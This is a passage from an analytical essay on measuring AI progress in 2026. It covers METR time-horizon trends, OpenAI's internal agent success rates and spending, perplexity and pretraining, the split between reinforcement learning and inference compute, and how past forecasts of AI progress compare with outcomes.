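They also report that this model fits METR's data better than METR's own exponential, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340, though they warn that the comparison isn't rigorous because their model has more parameters. These numbers mean little, as another of their results shows. When they replaced the two S-curves with two exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. That version includes METR's single exponential as a special case (when $\gamma_2$ is zero), so its error could hardly have been eight times that of METR's exponential if both had been fitted the same way. Much of the difference must come from how they fitted the curves rather than from the curves' shapes.

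The two forecasts nearly coincide until July 2026, so results from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview can't show which forecast is better, and later data are a better test. In the formula, $r$ is half of its maximum at its inflection point, so the factor $1+\gamma_2 r$ cannot double after that. If base ability has already nearly levelled off, the best model's horizon should therefore never reach twice its June 2026 level. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass that limit in late September.

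There is no sign so far of the predicted plateau. METR's November results still show exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, but a doubling time fitted to a long series of models would change little if growth had been flat for only the last few months. The ECI, which has closely tracked time horizons in the past, is more useful here. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was slightly above the ECI trend, though a plateau should have started to pull it below the trend by then. The two-part forecast therefore looks wrong on timing, but a few months of data can't rule out a later plateau.

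Ge and colleagues could reply that they always said a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could keep the exponential going. If horizons keep doubling, they could simply add a third S-curve. To make the hypothesis testable, they would have to name the third ability and predict when it will level off. They describe a more modest aim, which is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They are right that these forecasts are fragile, because in February 2026 the same 15 horizons supported both a plateau by the end of the year and a tenfold rise.

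## Does work outside benchmarks show the same pace?

Records from inside AI companies show how agents handle the vague, half-finished or badly explained jobs that METR's tasks leave out. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. Google followed with a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

### The success rates inside OpenAI

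For OpenAI's first report, on September 6, an AI agent classified researchers' tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were unclear, for example, leaving out the unclear ones would give a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A task could also count as a success if a person helped, and in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had intervened at least once.

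OpenAI's second report, on November 18, used a revised method and gave success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary widely by type of work. Some figures in the table come from OpenAI, and others come from the same report through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

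| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for writing code, even though programming is supposed to be what AI does best. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit into a large existing system, which benchmarks rarely test.

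These differences make the averages hard to interpret. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates above. If researchers shifted to 70% monitoring, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the increase since March. Saving a sample of the March tasks and giving the same ones to each new model would be more informative.

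### Spending grew much faster than success

OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 in August to $23,000 in October. For each researcher, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May.

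Running time is a poor measure of progress because it reflects little of the output's quality, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea scores higher on this measure than one that finds a good idea in an hour. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024, so they haven't improved 11 times as fast. The two versions use different tests, and iXBT notes that OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

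The researchers clearly value their agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers aren't a reliable measure of what the agents are worth. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

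They also complained that agents have poor research judgment and produce work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas with Codex.

### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He uses the company data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

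He compares these with benchmark predictions. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with each rise of about five ECI points, so a model's ECI score gives an expected horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the actual figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the actual figure. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

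Part of this gap comes from the conversion, because the nine-hour prediction extrapolates beyond the measurements on the METR chart that Naam shows. The longest 80% horizon on that chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

A large gap wouldn't by itself mean slow progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly closes gaps like this. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. This claim depends entirely on OpenAI's data, since Google's chart covers only one period.

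### How success can double while the 80% horizon barely moves

It seems odd that agents could become twice as successful at tasks of a given length while their 80% horizon hardly changed. But OpenAI's four headline figures can show both. METR's curve for the success rate $p$ can be rewritten as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)$$

Here $t$ is again the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the slope. Two success rates are enough to determine $\beta$ and $h$. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7. Fitting one curve to the March figures and another to the October figures gives:

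| | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope $\beta$ | 1.00 | 0.66 | | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at close to the pace of METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon grew almost four times more slowly. The 80% horizon lagged because agents improved most on the longest tasks. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and on a flatter curve the 80% horizon is further below the 50% horizon. If the slope had stayed the same as in March, October's 46% success rate would have given an 80% horizon of 36 minutes.

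Skeptics and enthusiasts can therefore both quote this dataset accurately. The 50% horizon is more trustworthy because it lies just outside the range of the data, whereas the 80% horizon requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes, and if it were 33%, the horizon would be 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes. It's therefore partly luck that this rough calculation matches Naam's 16 minutes, especially since he adjusted the data first. Success rates on short tasks are a much better basis for an 80% horizon.

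Even with better data, June to October is a short period, because a doubling every 3.6 months implies growth of only about 2.2 times in four months. METR's own 80% horizons can also stall for a while, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5.

### What Naam's adjustment does

Agents sometimes fail because researchers gave them an ambiguous or impossible task, or because a tool they depend on has an error. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this, so his 16-minute figure is more favorable to AI than one based on the company's raw data.

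One way to gauge how much such failures should change the estimate is to assume that a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible, and that success on the rest follows a curve with October's slope. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% | 50% horizon looks too short by | 80% horizon looks too short by |
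|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | | |
| 5% | 84% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 89% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 15% | 94% | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 20% | 100% | 2.2 times | no 80% horizon at any length |

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would never get above 80%. METR checks its tasks, so its benchmark contains far fewer bad ones than an ordinary working day does.

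Naam says that uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much, which seems right for the horizon's current level. If he had assumed that 10% of tasks were impossible when the true share was 15%, correcting the mistake would make OpenAI's horizon almost three times longer but still leave a gap of more than tenfold. His claim about growth is weaker, because the share of impossible tasks could change from month to month as researchers try agents on new kinds of work.

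It also isn't clear that the adjustment is appropriate. A good colleague asks what an ambiguous request means, so someone who wants to know how much work a company can hand over should probably count a failure to ask as the agent's mistake. Someone measuring the agent's technical ability should leave the task out. Naam describes the adjustment only for OpenAI's data, so the figures for OpenAI and Google may not be comparable.

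### Whose hours?

The people METR timed are skilled but new to the code. Employees usually know their own code well, and Wiblin thinks they could in some cases finish a benchmark task in a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced insider, its 16 minutes could correspond to as much as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, or roughly six months of progress at METR's latest rate. But a tenfold speedup is the top of the range, so familiarity probably explains less of the gap than this.

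METR anticipated the problem in its original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which argues that in under a decade agents will be able to do a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks, even if every measurement is off by a factor of 10.

But the error may vary with the length of the task. If a newcomer needs an hour to get to know the code, a task that takes an insider 10 minutes takes the newcomer 70, seven times as long, while an eight-hour task takes nine hours, only an eighth longer. For an agent that progressed from the first task to the second, task length would have doubled 5.6 times in the insider's hours but only 2.9 times in the newcomer's. In that case, METR's chart would understate growth at work, whereas it would overstate it if longer tasks bring more complications.

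Changes in what researchers delegate also make success rates hard to interpret. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly gave agents higher-level and longer tasks. The success rates understate how much agents improved if tasks of the same length have also become harder, but overstate it if researchers have mostly learned which tasks not to delegate. Both could be happening, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

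### When delegation starts to save time

An agent doesn't have to succeed 80% of the time to be useful. Suppose that explaining a task and checking the result takes a fraction $c$ of the time needed to do it yourself, and that you do the whole task yourself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time, as a fraction of doing the task without AI, is

$$c+(1-p)$$

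so delegation saves time whenever $p$ is greater than $c$. Let $c$ be 0.3. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating a two-to-four-hour task would take 7% longer than doing it by hand. At October's 46%, it would save 16%. A steady improvement can therefore turn a tool from a nuisance into a help within months, and users may describe this as a sudden breakthrough. Wiblin gives a similar explanation for the excitement of December 2025, when programmers found that they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do long projects even though overall progress was on its existing trend.

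METR's best-known field experiment seems to have tested AI that fell short of this threshold. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, as Becker (2025) describes in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. They had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

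This is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, including those of OpenAI's staff. It is much weaker evidence about current AI, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects so well that explaining a problem to the AI could take longer than fixing it.

METR's follow-up in February 2026 couldn't determine how much newer tools help, because of selection effects and other measurement difficulties. If developers who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it, or hold back the issues on which they most want to use it, the trial measures only the people and tasks that AI helps least. This bias gets worse as the tools become more useful.

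### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

These figures may look like proof that the gains in coding are an illusion, but a simple calculation shows how real gains can shrink on the way to a release. Treat the 180% increase as a 2.8-fold rise in coding speed, and suppose coding is a share $f$ of the work behind a release. If everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of

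$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/2.8}$$

This gives a 1.3-fold increase in releases when coding is about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, so doubling the models' coding ability again could hardly affect the number of releases.

Some of the extra activity may also be worthless. AI can produce more code for the same feature, and low-quality code creates work for reviewers. The flat downloads suggest that many of the additional releases found few users, though people have limited time to try even good software. These figures don't measure how fast the models are improving, but they show that an improvement in coding ability can bring people a much smaller benefit.

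### Slow adoption or slow progress?

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% on the same Census question in the eight months between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. This is a slow rise compared with the models' test scores, but it measures adoption, which a firm can put off because of cost, privacy, law or habit even if the latest model could do the work. The survey also counts a company that runs a thousand agents the same as one that occasionally uses a chatbot.

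Spending suggests a much faster pace than adoption does. By Wiblin's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, which would multiply it eightfold in a year. Revenue can grow faster than adoption partly because firms already using AI are buying much more of it. But revenue is no better than adoption as a measure of capability, because sales can surge when a slightly better model becomes good enough to make delegating work to it worthwhile.

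*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most careful case for expecting slow effects. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that most of the benefits of a new AI method arrive only after it has become a useful product, people have adopted it, and organizations have changed how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which took decades. Better models speed up only the first part of this process.

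Their argument also applies to capability itself. Much of what makes someone good at a job is knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI system may be able to acquire it only by being used in that job. Where mistakes are dangerous, such use has to expand slowly. If they are right, benchmark scores can keep rising quickly while AI's ability to do the corresponding job improves more slowly, and the next model won't automatically close the gap.

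This view fits much of the evidence. Code is growing faster than software, the number of firms using AI is rising gradually, and agents do far worse at OpenAI's messy tasks than benchmark trends would suggest. Hanania, a writer who shares the view, says its supporters prefer market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. But market indicators don't all support it, because few industries of this size, if any, have had sales grow as fast as AI's did in 2026.

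OpenAI's data help separate adoption from capability because its researchers face almost none of the usual obstacles. They get the newest models early, know how to use them and can spend thousands of dollars a day. Slow adoption therefore can't explain why agents fail at more than half of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. It can't explain the doubling since March either, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI lab is the workplace where model developers have the most feedback and the strongest motive to improve. Comparable monthly success rates from a hospital or a law firm would test their view much better, but neither OpenAI's nor Google's figures cover such work.

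## Did the predicted slowdown come, and what has driven the gains since?

Commentators have twice said that AI progress was slowing, first in November 2024, amid reports that larger models were disappointing, and again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Newer data make it possible to check what they got right.

### Late 2024: bigger models disappoint

Until 2024, labs improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. They built larger models and trained them on more data. When news outlets reported that OpenAI's next big model, Orion, didn't reliably outperform GPT-4, many people concluded that this approach had stopped working.

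Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* collects explanations from that month. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal software company Spellbook, thought some labs had relied too much on "just feeding in more language", which is in limited supply. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said an approach based on size was bound to hit a limit. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called it a fantasy that language models would reach human-level intelligence through scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating.

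In December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told the largest machine learning conference that the pretraining era was ending because there was no more internet data to train on. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out that Sutskever had said pretraining "as we know it" would end, which leaves room for other ways to improve it.

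These arguments were about pretraining, but the labs had already found another source of gains. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, two months before the November reports. In mid-2023, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it this kind of training could be scaled up. People inside the company had therefore known for more than a year about a source of gains that outsiders left out of their reasoning. In the half-year when the slowdown became conventional wisdom, o1-mini and o1 raised the ECI record by more than it had risen in the previous two years.

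Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored below o1, which seemed to confirm that large pretraining runs no longer paid off.

### August 2025: GPT-5

Altman had raised expectations very high before GPT-5 came out. At the launch, OpenAI showed charts whose bars didn't match their numbers. The system that selects which questions get longer reasoning also malfunctioned on the first day, so many users got worse answers than they should have. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and argued that labs had switched from building much bigger models to refining the ones they had, which brought smaller gains.

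Newport was right about the switch, but GPT-5 seemed like a small step partly because people compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. GPT-4 had arrived with few releases in between, so users saw its whole improvement over GPT-3.5 at once. On the ECI, GPT-4 was 7 points better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 was 24 points better than GPT-4. The second gain was more than three times as large, but it was spread across several releases over 29 months.

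The trend then continued, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was 17 points ahead of GPT-5.

### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal measure of pretraining for models from GPT-3.5 onward. The figures bear directly on the claims made in 2024.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score a model, OpenAI shows it text that it kept out of training and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average error:

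$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th correct token. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 25%, the errors are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04. A model that predicted everything with certainty would score 0.

Perplexity is $e^L$, and $e^{-L}$ is the probability the model typically gives the correct token (a geometric mean). The last two columns below are calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

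| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

A rise of only seven points, from 40% to 47%, separates a model that can't do competition mathematics from one that can do research. The gap is small because most tokens are easy for any model, so the average moves only a little when a model gets better at the few that require understanding. Pachocki says that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what the next range will bring.

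### Almost three years without much change

On OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It improved sharply starting with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

If the chart is right, the skeptics of 2024 were right about pretraining, at least in the models that OpenAI sold. They were wrong to infer that AI progress would slow. The ECI rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the quality of the underlying prediction barely changed, so nearly all of that rise must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

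GPT-4.5 is the exception. It was much larger than other models of its time and predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5 did over a year later, so the larger training run did produce a better predictor. But OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for it, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew it from sale to developers within months. The skeptics' claim that bigger models had stopped improving was therefore wrong, though it would have been about right to say that they weren't worth the money in 2025.

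Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 also gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the training matters. The two have similar log-perplexity, but the Pro version of GPT-5.5 scores about 160 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6.

The improvement since GPT-5.3 is puzzling because the ECI kept rising at about the same pace as before. If pretraining suddenly sped up in 2026, one might expect the ECI to have sped up too. Perhaps pretraining took over as the main source of progress when gains from reasoning became harder to get, or perhaps OpenAI's chart exaggerates the change.

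### Reasons to distrust the chart

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, has raised the second possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. This could happen in several ways.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can make a model look worse than an equally good one. VentureBeat's *Hidden costs in AI deployment* lists cl100k as GPT-4's tokenizer and the newer o200k as GPT-4o's. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to guess. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new. GPT-4's total error on it is 910, so its score, the average error per token, is 0.91. An equally good model with the new tokenizer has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its score is 910/950, or 0.96, which looks worse.

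OpenAI's later models may therefore have improved more than the flat stretch suggests, unless OpenAI corrected for the change. But the change can't easily explain the drop in 2026, because OpenAI was already using o200k for the models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to *Reverse engineering the GPT-5 tokenizer*.

The test text is another concern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that there isn't much of it. Testing every model on the same tokens reduces random error in comparisons, because an unusually hard file worsens all the scores. Leakage would be a bigger problem, because if newer training data contain code that closely resembles the snapshot, newer models will predict it better without being better in general. A model can also improve at predicting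 code without improving as much at law or medicine.

Comparing labs is harder still because, as Mint's *Explained* notes, perplexity scores are comparable only with the same test data and tokenization. Microsoft met both conditions, because OpenAI let it use the test set and the two companies share a tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that other labs could remove the tokenizer's effect by dividing the error by the number of bytes in the text rather than tokens. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

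Even a perfect model would make some error, because some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable. Nobody knows how large this minimum error is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

OpenAI states that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. This is the measure's biggest limitation, and anyone who tracked AI by perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress of 2024 and 2025.

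### Training compute and efficiency

Labs can improve pretraining by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

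Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute", the computation the old methods would have needed to get the same result. The central estimate is about 13-fold a year, with a range of about 7 to 26.

These rates seem hard to reconcile with a log-perplexity that stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A likely explanation is that OpenAI used its efficiency gains to make models cheaper. Developers paid $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $10 for GPT-5, for about the same quality of prediction. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to cost, but a sixfold fall is hard to explain without large savings. Cheaper tokens also made it affordable for models to write thousands of them before answering, so efficiency gains may have given users better reasoning.

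OpenAI attributes the turn in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from computing.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning in answers of a fixed length, and it can teach the model to make good use of much longer answers. The difference matters for the pace of progress because a lab pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

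In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to inference compute. He assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off what it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed the improvement over the older model at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest to inference compute.

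| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers had up to 30 times as many tokens and cost up to 30 times as much. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier put the split at about half and half. They counted the reasoning model as using no extra computation when its thinking was switched off, but even then it wrote about twice as much as the older model.

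Ord's percentages show where the cost falls better than they show what caused the gains. The older model couldn't have gained those 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because it hadn't been trained to make good use of the extra tokens. The improvement depended on both the training and the tokens, so it can't be neatly divided between them. His data also come from only two models from one company, early in the history of reasoning models. He says the more important comparison is between successive generations of reasoning models, for which outsiders lack the data.

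Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He bases this on the charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep.

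That figure depends heavily on the slopes. Taken literally, the numbers above give about 4,000. If better training methods doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, the figure would fall to roughly 100, and training would scale as well as inference does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites research in which one method had more than twice the slope of another, though at much smaller scales than o1. It also notes that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis.

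Ord's other argument is harder to rebut. Reinforcement learning started out using very little computation, so labs could increase it enormously at low cost. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a 100-fold increase only doubles the total, but the next 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Gains that came from scaling up reinforcement learning therefore can't continue in the same way for long.

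### Does the extra cost last?

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks usually need longer answers, but argues that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it could cost $500 two years later.

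Epoch AI acknowledges that this may partly be because benchmarks overstate what small models can do. Labs often train small models to imitate larger ones, and the small models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen rapidly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

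Both sides can therefore be right. If each year's best new ability needs ten times as much computation as the previous year's, and costs fall five- to tenfold a year, users can get the new ability a year later for one to two times what they used to pay. Expensive inference would then delay the benefits of progress by about a year but would not stop progress.

Costs can also rise because models are doing bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes dividing the cost of a task by what a person would charge for it. Suppose one model does a $100 task for $5, and its successor does a $1,000 task for $50. The cost is ten times higher, but AI still costs 5% as much as a person. Ord's worry about gains that depend on extra computation would apply only if that percentage rose, for example if the successor needed $500. On this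 view, most recent progress probably didn't rely on unsustainable increases in computation.

More reasoning doesn't always cost more. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored far better at maximum reasoning effort than with no reasoning, and the maximum-effort run cost about half as much.

The supply of chips limits how far labs can go. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or almost fivefold a year. The figure is rough, but growth has clearly been very fast. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that demand will soon exceed supply if current trends continue, especially for agents, which have to process long histories. People who want the best models would then pay more, and everyone else would use smaller ones that keep improving.

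### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to trace a single jump to its causes. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it scored about 161 in April 2026, against about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives these scores, which were read off Anthropic's graph. A gain of 8 points used to take about six months, but the eight months in the paper's title comes from Anthropic's fitted trend lines, so even the size of the jump is uncertain by about a third.

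The simplest explanation is a larger model. A leak before the announcement, covered in *AI #162*, described Mythos as bigger than Anthropic's Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used Anthropic's chip supply to guess that training took about $10^{27}$ operations. That is close to the industry's long-run trend, but it may have been a big step up for Anthropic.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI, and it withheld the details as sensitive. If the interviews are reliable, they rule out significant AI help as the explanation for these gains. We still can't tell whether the gains came from a larger model or better methods, since a research advance could have made the larger model worth training.

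Anthropic's scoring, which includes its own internal benchmarks, might also explain part of the jump. Naam had Claude convert the scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but at least one of the older models on his graph has the wrong score. Scoring seems unlikely to explain most of the jump, because Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 the same way nine days later, and that model's score fit the old trend. A general bias in the benchmarks should have raised both models' scores.

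Opus 4.7 is also the best evidence for the size explanation. A better method that worked at any size would probably have helped a smaller model too, unless Anthropic had already finished training that model.

Outside tests confirm that Mythos was a real advance, but they don't establish how big it was. AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had ever measured on cyber tasks. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that a jump of this size should bring the time horizon to 87 hours, far above METR's rough estimate of 16. The true figure could be higher than 16 hours, but METR's results can be explained without an extraordinary jump.

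Greenblatt had suspected that better or larger pretraining was behind both Mythos and OpenAI's next model, codenamed Spud. OpenAI's perplexity figures, published months later, support his guess about OpenAI. Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, but a sharp drop in perplexity at Mythos and none at Opus 4.7 would be strong evidence that pretraining was behind Mythos too.

### Forecasts against outcomes

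Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute's more recent panel of experts has also underestimated gains on benchmarks.

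One miss on a 2.3% forecast could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction are evidence of bias. The forecasters' success in other fields apparently didn't help them much in one that was changing this fast.

AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In August 2026, its authors estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in their scenario. If that ratio stayed constant, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about May and the end of that year. The delay could grow, though, because progress in the scenario speeds up after March 2027.

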